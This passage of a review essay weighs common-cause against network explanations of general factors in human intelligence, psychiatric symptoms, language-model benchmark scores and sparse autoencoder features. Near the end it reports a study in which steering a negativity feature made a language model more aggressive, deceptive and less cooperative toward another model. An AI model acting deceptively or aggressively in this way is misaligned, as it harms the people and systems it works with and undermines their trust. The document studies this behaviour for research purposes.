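Schooling lasts longer than laboratory training and has larger effects. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants. The estimates came from three kinds of study, each designed to account for the fact that more intelligent children tend to stay in school longer.

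Studies that compared people with similar earlier test scores but different amounts of education found a gain of 1.20 IQ points (.08 standard deviations) per additional year. Studies of reforms that made children stay in school longer found a gain of 2.06 points (.14 standard deviations). Norway introduced one of these reforms at different times in different areas, so researchers could compare children under the old and new rules. Studies that used birthday cutoffs for school entry, which put children of nearly the same age in different grades, found a gain of 5.23 points (.35 standard deviations), but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no such study that followed children into adulthood. Corrections for publication bias reduced the three estimates to 1.09, 1.37 and 4.24 points.

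The reforms are the best evidence that schooling causes a lasting gain, because legislators rather than families changed the amount of education. Their effect did not shrink measurably between tests at age 18 and age 71. The first design is weaker. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that its estimates for higher education shrink once researchers allow for error in the earlier test. Such error was also a problem in the vocabulary studies. It matters here because, among people with equal earlier scores, those who stay in education are probably more able.

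Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not determine whether the gains come from g, because most studies reported results for separate tests. Scores rose on tests of reasoning and memory as well as knowledge. In the birthday studies, scores rose by 6.2 points on tests of material taught at school and by 3.8 points on other tests.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten tests at about 70. They compared a model in which education affected the tests only through g, a second in which it also affected two tests directly, and a third in which it affected only separate tests, not g. The third fitted best, with an AIC 19 points lower than the first and 10 points lower than the second. Education had direct links of .06 to .15 with seven tests, the strongest with memory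 for a story, and none with the three tests of holding and rearranging letters, numbers or positions.

Error in the test at age 11 could produce part of these links. Differences in ability that the test missed would create an apparent effect of education on g of about .04 if its reliability were .9, or about .10 if it were .8, compared with the first model's estimate of .15. But such differences should raise scores on all ten tests in proportion to their loadings, which would favour the model with a path through g, so they do not easily explain why the model without that path fitted better.

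A defender of g can accept this result as showing that school teaches useful skills without changing g. IQ scores would then be an imperfect measure of changes in g. Mutualism might predict some gain on the three remaining tests. If seven of the 16 simulated processes each rose by .10, the other nine would eventually rise by .06. A study with a sample of 1,091 would detect an effect of that size only about half the time, so finding no gain is only weak evidence against mutualism.

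Schooling is also a poor test of spreading effects because it acts directly on many abilities. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes several ways schooling might improve cognition. Knowledge may give people better strategies for remembering and reasoning, as mutualism would suggest, but lessons may also exercise memory and reasoning directly. If reasoning improves after an extra year of school, either process could explain it.

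### Brain damage

Brain damage can remove an ability that researchers could not ethically remove in an experiment. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both medial temporal lobes from Henry Molaison to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of events, yet he scored 112 on an IQ test two years later. Under a common-cause model, the operation destroyed something specific to memory and spared g.

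Van der Maas and colleagues reply that abilities may depend on one another only while they develop. Short-term memory might help someone acquire a skill but play no part once the skill is automatic. This is plausible, but their equation does not include it, because each process depends on the others' current levels at every age. If one of the 16 processes disappeared, the average level of the rest would fall from 12 to 10, or almost three standard deviations. The model could explain selective damage in adults only if its links weakened with age or gains outlasted the support that produced them.

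Damage in childhood is therefore a better test. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with early damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for remembering events. They had severe difficulty remembering daily events, but had attended ordinary schools, and their language and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range. If their memory for events was effectively absent, the equal-links model fails badly. But if it was three standard deviations below average, the model predicts a loss of only half a standard deviation in other abilities, which is too small to detect in three cases. Memory for events may also affect other abilities less than it does in the model.

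Larger studies look for brain damage that lowers scores on many tests. In 2010 Jan Gläscher and colleagues mapped the injuries of 241 patients and linked lower g scores to damage in a network of frontal and parietal regions and the fibres that connect them. In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues found that damage to frontal and parietal regions used in many demanding tasks predicted lower fluid intelligence, whereas damage to language regions predicted poorer verbal fluency.

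These results fit a common cause located in that network. They fit process overlap theory at least as well, since under that theory, damage to executive processes should lower scores on many tests. A mutualism model with a few central processes could also explain them. Strokes and tumours destroy neighbouring tissue and cut connections, so a broad loss may mean that the injury damaged several processes at once.

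### Treating insomnia

In psychiatry, the most informative trials treat one symptom and measure the others. In *The effects of improving sleep on mental health (OASIS)*, Freeman, Sheaves and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 3,755 students with insomnia at 26 British universities to usual care or to six online sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, each lasting about 20 minutes. The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations, where positive numbers indicate improvement.

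| Outcome | After 10 weeks | After 22 weeks | 10-week effect as a share of the effect on insomnia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 1.11 | 1.12 | 100% |
| Depression | .48 | .42 | 43% |
| Anxiety | .33 | .28 | 30% |
| Hallucinations | .24 | .23 | 22% |
| Paranoia | .19 | .24 | 17% |
| Mania | −.31 | −.25 | worse |

The network theory predicts this pattern of a large change in the treated symptom and smaller changes in others. *Sleep and schizophrenia*, a later review, calls the trial the most definitive evidence so far that better sleep can improve psychotic experiences, though the students were not psychiatric patients. If the therapy changed only sleep, a pure common-cause model would predict no improvement in paranoia.

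But the therapy also taught relaxation and mindfulness and encouraged students to set aside time to reflect on the day, all of which could reduce anxiety directly. The control group received no comparable program, so hope and attention could also have improved the treated students' answers. The depression questionnaire includes a question about sleep, and a one-point fall on that question would account for about a third of the 2.83-point difference in depression.

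Lowering p, the general liability to mental disorder, would not alone explain why the therapy improved insomnia more than twice as much as depression and almost six times as much as paranoia. A common-cause account would need a specific effect on sleep as well as a small general one. The increase in mania also seems to be evidence against a general improvement, although Freeman and colleagues suggest that it may partly reflect better well-being, because the mania scale asks about cheerfulness, self-confidence and needing less sleep.

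They also tested whether the therapy reduced paranoia by improving sleep. Improvement in sleep by week 3 accounted for 30 percent of the therapy's effect on paranoia at week 10, while improvement in paranoia by week 3 accounted for only 4 percent of the therapy's effect on sleep. They take this asymmetry as support for a causal path from sleep to paranoia. But the therapy changed sleep much more than paranoia, by .61 against .15 at week 3 and by 1.11 against .19 at week 10. If sleep and paranoia predicted each other equally strongly, these effect sizes alone would make the first percentage about 24 times the second. The reported ratio is only about 8, so the asymmetry gives no reason to prefer one direction.

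Half of the participants dropped out, with more dropouts in the treatment group, and only 18 percent of those offered the therapy reached the sixth session. The main results held under several assumptions about the missing answers, so random assignment gives good evidence that the program improved several kinds of symptom. The evidence that it did so by improving sleep is weaker, but the effect on sleep was large enough that better sleep is the most natural explanation for at least part of the benefit.

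### Choosing targets from a patient's network

If symptoms cause one another, a therapist might do more good by treating the symptom with the most influence in a particular patient's network. Cheri Levinson and colleagues tried this with eating disorders in an open trial published in 2023. They estimated each patient's network from repeated phone reports and used it to choose the parts of the treatment. An open trial has no randomly assigned comparison group, so it can show that the procedure is workable, but not that targets chosen using the network were better than those a therapist would have chosen.

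The choice of target symptoms also depends on who analyses the data. In 2020 Jojanneke Bastiaansen and colleagues gave 12 research teams the same diary data from one patient with depression and anxiety and asked which symptoms to treat. The teams used different methods and recommended between 0 and 16 targets. A symptom's centrality is already a doubtful guide to its influence. This variation also makes the advice hard to test, because a failed trial could always be due to the wrong analysis.

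A fair trial would give all patients the same therapist time and the same treatment modules. It would randomly assign them to receive the modules in an order based on the network or on a simpler rule, such as starting with the patient's worst symptom. Better results in the network group would show that the network contained useful information, but not that its arrows were causal, because a symptom that best reflects a common cause might also be a good place to start treatment.

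### Interventions that change several things

In 2020 the philosopher Markus Eronen argued that psychological interventions are typically "fat-handed", meaning that they change several variables at once. Therapy for insomnia and an extra year of school both have this problem. Researchers often cannot check which other variables changed, because the treatment may also influence how people answer the questionnaires that measure them. Memory training tends instead to change too little, since it can improve scores on an exercise without improving the underlying ability.

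A clean test of whether changing one ability or symptom affects others would first have to show that the target changed. A memory study would need gains on several tests that the participants never practised, and a sleep study would need to show better sleep in recordings as well as self-reports. The control group in the sleep study should receive the other ingredients of the treatment, such as relaxation and regular contact, without the part that targets sleep.

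Comparing several treatments for the same target would be more informative. Suppose a drug, a strict sleep schedule and a quieter bedroom all improve sleep, by different amounts. If better sleep is what reduces paranoia, a treatment that improves sleep twice as much should reduce paranoia about twice as much, regardless of its other effects. If paranoia falls equally under all three, or falls only with the drug, something other than sleep is probably responsible. Treating worry and measuring sleep would test for an effect in the opposite direction.

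Researchers would also have to state beforehand which other variables should change, by how much and when. For mutualism, the best design would produce a large, lasting gain in one ability in children who are still developing, and test them for a year or two afterwards. Averaging several outcome tests would make the study more sensitive. In the 16-process model, if training raised its target by one standard deviation, averaging the 15 untrained processes would reduce the required sample from about 570 people per group to about 310. With a gain of .30 standard deviations, the study would still need about 3,400 people per group.

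## The general factor in language models' benchmark scores

The large experiments needed to test mutualism are hard to run on children, but researchers can train copies of the same language model under different conditions. A language model is a program that learns to predict text. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a dispute like the one about g arises for models too.

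### A stronger factor than in people

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged .73, compared with .45 to .50 among people. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac called this factor "artificial general ability", but left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise that models acquire in training.

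The general factor (g) is stronger in these models than in people partly because of the tests and the range of models sampled. The median reliability of the tests was .97, so measurement error hardly weakened the correlations. The three knowledge tests correlated at .98 or .99 and were in effect one test. The models also varied widely in size, from about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to many billions. A human sample that mixed toddlers with adults would show a very strong g too.

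A single factor did not fit the scores well, so Ilić and Gignac added a second factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. As with the Wechsler tests, a large general factor does not mean that one common cause explains all the correlations.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found an even stronger factor in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. It accounted for 75 percent of the variance, with loadings from .77 to .94. They also gave ten models tests adapted from neuropsychology. Scores on visual pattern puzzles correlated at only .09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, though with so few models the 95 percent interval runs from about −.57 to .68. This is weak evidence that the factor may look so general partly because most benchmarks use text.

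### Has the factor weakened?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected published scores for 39 models and argued that the general factor has recently declined. He measured it by the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. The table shows his results for four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

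| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance in first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | .72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | .90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | .73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | .43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall to specialization, including the arrival of reasoning models, which work through many steps before they answer. But the last period has only four models. Random scores for four models on four unrelated tests would give a first component of about 60 percent on average, so the observed 64 percent is almost no evidence about whether the factor persisted. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

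He is more confident about the earlier decline, which he calls real, but it is also uncertain. With eight models, a correlation of .90 has a 95 percent interval from .53 to .98, and with seven, a correlation of .73 has one from −.05 to .96. The average of six correlations is only slightly more precise, because they all come from the same few models.

Even a real decline in the correlations could occur without specialization. Suppose one common cause produces correlations of .90. If later models differ only 55 percent as much in that cause, because they are all fairly good, the correlations fall to .73 although nothing about the cause has changed. The correlations would fall further on benchmarks where most models score close to full marks.

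Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and correlated what remained. The average correlation was −.24, and he concludes that greater ability on one kind of task partly reduces ability on another. But removing the component produces a correlation of about this size whether or not the skills compete. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five remainders then add up to about zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. When five remainders add up to zero and have equal variances, their average correlation is −1/4, or −.25.

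The partial correlations used in network models would lead to the opposite conclusion. Krakauer found that the first component explained 90 percent of the variance in these data, which implies an average correlation of .875 among the five benchmarks. If all ten correlations had that value, the partial correlation between any two benchmarks would be +.24 with the other three held constant. The variation among Krakauer's remainders is more informative than their average. The remainders for competition mathematics and advanced science correlated at +.59, while those for school arithmetic and advanced science correlated at −.80, which suggests group factors beneath the general one.

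### Possible causes

Scale is the best-supported common cause, and developers can set it directly, which nobody can do with any proposed cause of human g. Ilić and Gignac cite an experiment that compared versions of Google's PaLM 2 with 4 to 16 billion parameters. Versions with more parameters performed better on 27 benchmarks, though the improvement was not linear on all of them.

Parameter count explains only part of the general factor, however. In Ilić and Gignac's sample the two correlated at .54. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 19 reasoning tasks and found that the average correlation between them fell from .64 to .48 after controlling for parameter count. Parameter count accounted for 47 percent of the variance in the dominant factor, so Kearns's description of that factor as apparently a proxy for scale is too strong.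 For parameter count alone to explain correlations of .64, it would have to correlate at .80 with every task, but its strongest relationship with any task was about .72.

But parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, because a small model trained on more text can outperform a larger one. None of these analyses controls for training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, so scale could explain more than they suggest.

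Krakauer raises three other possible explanations: release date, shared training data, and developers who tune their models to known benchmarks. He tested only release date. Removing a straight-line trend over time reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 percent, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Release date is more a marker than a cause, since newer models tend to have more compute, better data and better training methods.

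Differences in training data could explain the correlations, since a developer who filters text more carefully may improve a model in every subject at once. Text that every model was trained on equally cannot make some models better than others, so shared data does not explain the correlations in any simple way.

Benchmark scores may also correlate because the benchmarks require the same skills, as sampling theory proposes. Almost any benchmark requires a model to understand a question and answer in the expected form. Ilić and Gignac suggest that their narrow choice of tests may have inflated the factor.

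Finally, improvement in one skill could improve others during training, as in the mutualism model. Krakauer mentions mutualism as an explanation of human g, but none of these analyses tests it in language models. For mutualism to explain the correlations, models would have to differ in their resources for particular skills, such as the amount of mathematics in their training text, and gains in one skill would have to spread to others. Experiments can test whether gains spread in this way.

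### Training one skill and testing others

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring an interaction matrix. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful answers more likely, to train separate copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from each of four domains. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

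| Training | Math test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

All 12 effects on untrained domains are positive, as mutualism predicts, but the gains in science may have another explanation. The model began at 8 to 11 percent on a science test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25 percent, so it presumably often failed to give a usable answer. After training on math or logic, it still scored only 20 to 22 percent. Both gains could therefore come from learning to answer in the right form, with no improvement in science.

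Logic training also raised math scores almost as much as math training did. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned a lot of math from its original training text, and that practice of almost any kind activated it. *REASONING GYM* (2025) similarly reports that models trained on games performed poorly at the games but improved by 21.8 percent in algebra. If their skill at games hardly improved, it cannot explain the gain in algebra.

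It is fairer to compare copies that have all had the same training in the target skill, because all of them have then learned how to answer. Yang and colleagues also made this comparison, training some copies in another domain first. Under mutualism, the earlier skill should help. Across the 12 comparisons, five scores rose and seven fell, with an average change of −1.2 points. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the largest were losses. Logic scores were 7.6 points lower when science training came first, and math scores were 5.0 points lower.

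The order of training also affected the scores. A copy trained on math and then science scored 83 percent in math and 41 percent in science, while a copy trained in the reverse order scored 78 and 25 percent. In the mutualism model, the final levels do not depend on the starting levels. Training on science and logic together, by contrast, improved both. The same two skills can therefore help or hinder each other depending on the schedule, and a fixed link between them cannot represent both effects.

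The training method can change whether training on one skill helps or hurts others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a Qwen model only on math. Reinforcement learning raised its programming score from 29.7 to 40.6 and left its instruction-following score about the same. Training it to imitate a stronger model's solutions lowered the programming score to 21.9 and the instruction-following score from 69.2 to 42.3, although its math improved almost as much as with reinforcement learning.

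Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, then used the same math problems to train that Qwen model and Google's Gemma. Both improved at math, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Google had already trained this version of Gemma to follow instructions, so Gemma may have had less to gain from learning how to answer. This cannot be a general rule, because *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on code helped other reasoning in a model that already followed instructions, but could impair it in the untuned version.

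Cheng and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses each of its strategies. After math training, the Qwen model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 instead of 3.24), and only 13 percent of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. Performance on other tasks would then improve if they need the strategies that training made more frequent, and decline if they need different ones. This explanation is closer to sampling theory than to mutualism, because the tasks share strategies and the skills do not affect one another.

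The topic of the training questions also does not always predict what a model learns. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), a teacher model guided a student model's answers to questions about code or science, and the student improved at math. The choice of teacher mattered more than the topic. An experimenter who meant to teach programming would also have taught math, which resembles the problem of fat-handed interventions in psychology, where an intervention changes more than its intended target.

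Other results show little transfer between math and code, or a trade-off. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) found that models fine-tuned only on one did not generalize to the other. In *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), training on examples selected for math gave scores of 42.5 in a math contest and 20.4 in programming, while training on examples selected for code gave 28.3 and 25.2.

### Repeating training with one ingredient changed

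Researchers can also change the text from which a model first learns, whereas they can't raise the same child twice and leave out arithmetic the second time. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on a collection of 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then repeated the training without math or without pure code.

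Including pure code in the training data lowered scores on math benchmarks by 14 percent overall. Including math improved competitive programming by up to 37 percent but lowered scores on reasoning about code by up to 17 percent. Zhao and colleagues call such losses negative coupling. However, they kept the total amount of text constant, so training on code meant training on less of everything else. The loss in math might come from the missing text rather than from a conflict between the skills. Zhao and colleagues say their experiment measures this kind of substitution.

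The effect of one kind of training text can also depend on its share of the mixture. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied only 30 percent of the training text. Programming results were best when three quarters of this portion was closely related to programming and one quarter was artificial exercises. Filling the whole portion with exercises gave worse results than including none.

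Unnoticed overlap between training datasets can look like transfer between skills. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) reports that training on a collection of mathematical web pages improved programming as well as math. The collection turned out to include millions of samples containing pieces of code, and the paper attributes the programming improvement to them. A researcher studying children could rarely search everything they had read for this kind of overlap.

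Models are also useful research subjects because every copy can start out identical, and a model can answer thousands of questions without tiring or learning from the test. But training from scratch is expensive, and two runs on the same data can differ by chance, so researchers need several runs per condition. Most of the transfer experiments used small models, and much larger ones may behave differently.

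To test mutualism directly, researchers could train each group of copies on extra text for one skill, without removing anything else, and confirm that the skill improved. The effects on the other skills would provide independent estimates of the links, which the 2006 simulations lacked. Researchers could then use the mutualism equations to predict how strongly benchmark scores should correlate among new models whose training mixtures varied at random, and train those models to check.

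## Whether features extracted from neural networks summarize interacting components

Benchmark scores measure a language model's behavior. Researchers can also record its internal activity and break it down into features, which are directions in that activity that seem to represent concepts such as sarcasm or guilt. A feature could be a single part of the network's computation, or it could summarize several parts that influence one another, as g might summarize several abilities.

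### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Many researchers assume that this vector is a sum of directions, one for each concept present, each weighted by how strongly its concept applies. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The directions must then overlap, so measuring along one also picks up part of the others.

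A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. It learns a dictionary of entries, each a direction *w* of length 1, and gives every entry an activation *z* of zero or more for each input. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − b − Σⱼ zⱼwⱼ‖² + 2λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the squared error in rebuilding the activity *x* from the active entries and a constant vector *b*. The second penalizes total activation, with a strength set by λ. Like the lasso in symptom networks, this penalty pushes most values to exactly zero. Some versions limit the number of active entries instead. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of this kind with about 131,000 entries, 64 of them active at a time.

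Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. They often then infer that the network builds its activity from these features, which is a much stronger claim. Shi and colleagues grade such claims, from the weakest, that a feature is present in the activity, to the strongest, that it explains the network's computation, and they require interventions for the higher grades. They also cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score on these evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the features.

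Even a feature that tracks a concept may add no information beyond what other features carry. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) found that only 129 of the 512 most active features from a small model helped predict whether a film review was positive once all the others were taken into account. Enkhbayar treats the rest as noise or spurious correlation, but this goes too far, because a feature for dates or place names can be real and have nothing to do with sentiment.

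### Components that fire together

Suppose two components of a network's activity have perpendicular directions and always fire together, each with a size of 1. Two separate entries would need activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single entry pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activity with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The joint entry therefore has the lower penalty, and this remains true when training slightly shrinks the activations.

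The calculation uses only the components' activity, with no information about what caused it. An earlier part of the network might activate both A and B, or the two might have strengthened each other until they always appeared together. The autoencoder would produce the same joint entry in both cases, and a researcher might give it a single name.

One-way dependence is even harder to recognize. Suppose A sometimes fires alone, but B fires only when A does, perhaps because A causes B to fire. The table gives the total activation needed with each of two pairs of entries.

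| Active components | Entries for A and B | Entries for A and for A with B |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 1.41 |

The second pair has a lower loss, and its two entries are never active together. A positive relationship between the components therefore appears as a negative one between the features. A researcher who built a network from the correlations between these features would conclude that they exclude each other.

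This is a special case of a result in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026), which derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under this objective. One condition is that no entry is active only when another is, which rules out separate entries for A and B here. The same condition explains why larger dictionaries often split a broad feature into narrower ones. For example, an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, splits into separate entries for its digits and its letters. Dorrell shows that the objective would split the concept of base64 even if the network had a general one, so the splitting doesn't show that the network lacks it. With unlimited entries, every distinct direction in the data eventually gets its own entry.

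Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that activity is a sparse sum of basic features, which they call atomic, and prove that larger dictionaries should recover more of these features, starting with the most common. Their example is someone who looks out every day at a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word for the pair would save effort, but describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for trees and sidewalks are better once the person also sees one without the other.

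The tests of the theory used two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their features, compared with at most 15 percent, and usually zero, for principal components. Broad features that had split in medium-sized dictionaries sometimes returned in larger ones.

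That last finding seems to contradict Dorrell because the two papers analyse different objectives. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active entries, so their objective does not penalize using two entries instead of one as long as the total stays within the limit. The researcher's choice of penalty therefore partly determines whether a broad feature remains.

The matches are good evidence that many features are not accidents of a single training run, but they are not evidence against interaction, because stable links between components would also produce stable features. Peng and colleagues also point out that no method of this kind can separate two features that always occur together. The most useful texts are therefore those in which one suspected component occurs without the others. Dorrell found that real dictionaries meet the optimality conditions on their training data but violate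 them more as the test data become less similar, so a joint entry learned from one collection may well not suit another.

### Hidden units and direct links

In one kind of neural network, the choice between common causes and direct links is exactly a choice between two ways of writing the same model. A restricted Boltzmann machine has visible units, which represent the data, and hidden units. Connections run only between the two groups, so visible units can correlate only through the hidden units they share. Its formula is

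P(v, h) = (1/Z) · exp(Σᵢ bᵢvᵢ + Σᵢₘ vᵢwᵢₘhₘ − Σₘ U(hₘ))

where *v* stands for the visible units, *h* for the hidden ones and *w* for the connections between them. The function *U* determines which values a hidden unit can take and how likely each one is.

Adding up the probabilities over all values of the hidden units leaves a model of the visible units alone, which now have direct links. di Sarra and Roudi (2026), in *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, give the links for several types of hidden unit. If the hidden units are normally distributed, the link between visible units *i* and *j* is

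Jᵢⱼ = Σₘ wᵢₘwⱼₘ

One hidden unit with connections of .7 to three visible units is equivalent to direct links of .49 between each pair. This equivalence comes from reversing the formula that turned an Ising network into a latent trait.

With hidden units that are either on or off, pairwise links are usually not enough. Suppose one such unit has connections of 2 to three visible units, and *U* is 4 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Define F(q) = log(1 + e^(q − 4)). The links are then

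pair: F(4) − 2F(2) + F(0) = .46

all three: F(6) − 3F(4) + 3F(2) − F(0) = .41

The second link applies only when all three visible units are on. In principle, someone who assumed that direct links only join pairs could infer a hidden unit from such a three-way link. But di Sarra and Roudi found that in machines with random connections, links among many units are generally weak unless the hidden units respond exponentially. *Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Models of Interacting Variables*, a 2021 paper, likewise found mostly links among few units in machines trained on images of handwritten digits. In practice, then, a hidden common cause can look much like a network of pairwise links. A network of direct links can also be approximated by a machine with hidden units, since a machine with enough on-off hidden units can approximate any distribution of the visible ones.

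Changing one visible unit does not show whether the visible units share a hidden cause, because the hidden unit responds and the other visible units shift exactly as they would if they were linked directly. The same problem arises when symptoms can deepen an underlying depression. Holding the hidden unit fixed does distinguish the two cases, because the visible units then stop responding to one another if they have no direct links. Detecting a common cause that its own effects can change therefore requires finding it and holding it fixed.

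### Where features can influence one another

In a language model, unlike in a Boltzmann machine, signals run in one direction through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. Two features of the same token in the same layer are parts of the same sum, and neither is an input to the other, so they cannot act on each other within one pass through the network.

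Features in the same layer can still correlate because of influence between layers. If feature A in layer 10 strengthens feature B in layer 11, and A is still present in layer 11, the two will appear there together. B could then strengthen A in layer 12. This exchange can continue only until the last layer, so a single pass allows only a limited version of mutualism. A feature can also affect other features at later tokens through attention, which passes information between tokens.

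Features can also affect one another during training. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues propose in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that strengthening one feature also strengthens others with similar directions. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of .3, adding 1 unit along the first raises the measurement along the second by .3. Researchers could in principle calculate these effects from the directions alone, whereas nobody has an independent estimate of the links between human abilities. However, the effect comes from overlap between directions, so it resembles sampling theory at least as much as mutualism.

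Structure that forms during training also produces general factors. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) estimated how strongly each of a small model's 16 attention heads supports or opposes particular next tokens. The first principal component explained 98.8 percent of the variance across heads early in training and 95.2 percent at the end, even though the heads had by then developed distinct patterns for different kinds of token. Wang, Baker and colleagues infer shared function from this joint variation, and compare the inference to the "guilt-by-association" logic of gene research. This is a reasonable way to find candidates for shared function, but heads can vary together because they depend on one another or have a common input, or because some tokens are easier to predict than others.

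Features can form a full loop when a model generates text, because its answer becomes part of its next input. A feature that affects the answer can then reactivate itself or other features in the next pass, for as long as the conversation lasts.

### Symptom features in a loop

Lee and colleagues, including Borsboom, used this loop to test whether the network theory of mental disorders applies to language models. They studied twelve models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families and mainly report results for Qwen3-32B.

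They chose twelve symptoms in six opposed pairs: depressed and manic mood, low self-esteem and grandiosity, negativity and positivity bias, guilt and lack of remorse, risk aversion and risk seeking, and self-harm and hostility. They left out symptoms that make no sense for a model, such as poor sleep. An ordinary sparse autoencoder might not have produced entries for these symptoms, so they added a term to the training objective. It rewarded twelve entries, one for each symptom, for identifying sentences that other language models had written and labelled as expressing that symptom. To steer the model, they added an entry's direction to its activity while it generated text.

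In the main experiment, a model answered the same 30 questions about its mood, self-esteem and so on at each of 50 steps. The prompt for each question contained the other 29 questions and the model's answers to them from the previous step, but not its previous answer to the question itself, so it could not simply repeat itself. The researchers steered one symptom for the first 25 steps and then stopped. They steered it only while the model answered the four questions most closely related to that symptom.

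Other symptom features became active during the steering, and many stayed active through the 25 steps after it ended. Depression features activated one another, as did mania features. The links between the two groups were weaker and mostly negative. A statistical search for causal links from each step to the next found dense loops within each group. Activity spread and persisted more in larger models, which also had more links.

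The features also affected behaviour. In simulations where the model could help another model or compete with it for resources, steering negativity bias made the model less cooperative and more aggressive, deceptive, apologetic and avoidant.

A separate experiment tested whether symptoms are harder to suppress when several are active together. The prompts activated either one symptom or several, then instructed the model to respond in a normal, neutral way. The model usually complied when one symptom was active, but the instruction reduced the activations less when several were, even after controlling for their initial strength. Larger models followed the instruction better overall, but this difference between one symptom and several grew with size. In most models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, the instruction instead reduced the activations more when several symptoms were active.

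These results match the network theory closely. Because steering is an intervention, the study is stronger than a survey of correlated symptoms. But a single persona could produce the same spread and persistence. Suppose each answer has a gloom score from 0 to 1, and the model gives every new answer the average gloom of the 29 answers in the prompt. Steering holds four answers at 1 while the other 26 start at 0. By step 25, the 26 have reached .98. After steering stops, all 30 stay at about .98 indefinitely. No symptom has a special link to any other, because gloom passes from one step to the next only through the average. If manic answers count as the opposite of gloomy ones, the example also produces two opposed groups.

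This persona is a common cause of the answers, but the answers can also change it, as visible units can change a hidden unit in a Boltzmann machine. The causal search could be right that raising guilt at one step raises low self-esteem at the next, without showing whether guilt acts on self-esteem directly or makes the model take on a generally depressed character.

The prompts make a persona an especially plausible explanation. They told the model that it was an agent "capable of subjective experience", asked it to describe that experience, and bluntly asked whether it was sad and depressed. A model trained on human writing would likely continue a series of depressed answers with another one.

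Another limitation is that the researchers labelled the symptoms in advance, so the experiment could not show whether the model groups these ideas differently. Many training sentences also expressed several symptoms at once, so the entry for guilt may respond partly to low self-esteem. This problem is smaller because the twelve directions were distinct, but distinct directions can still respond to some of the same sentences.

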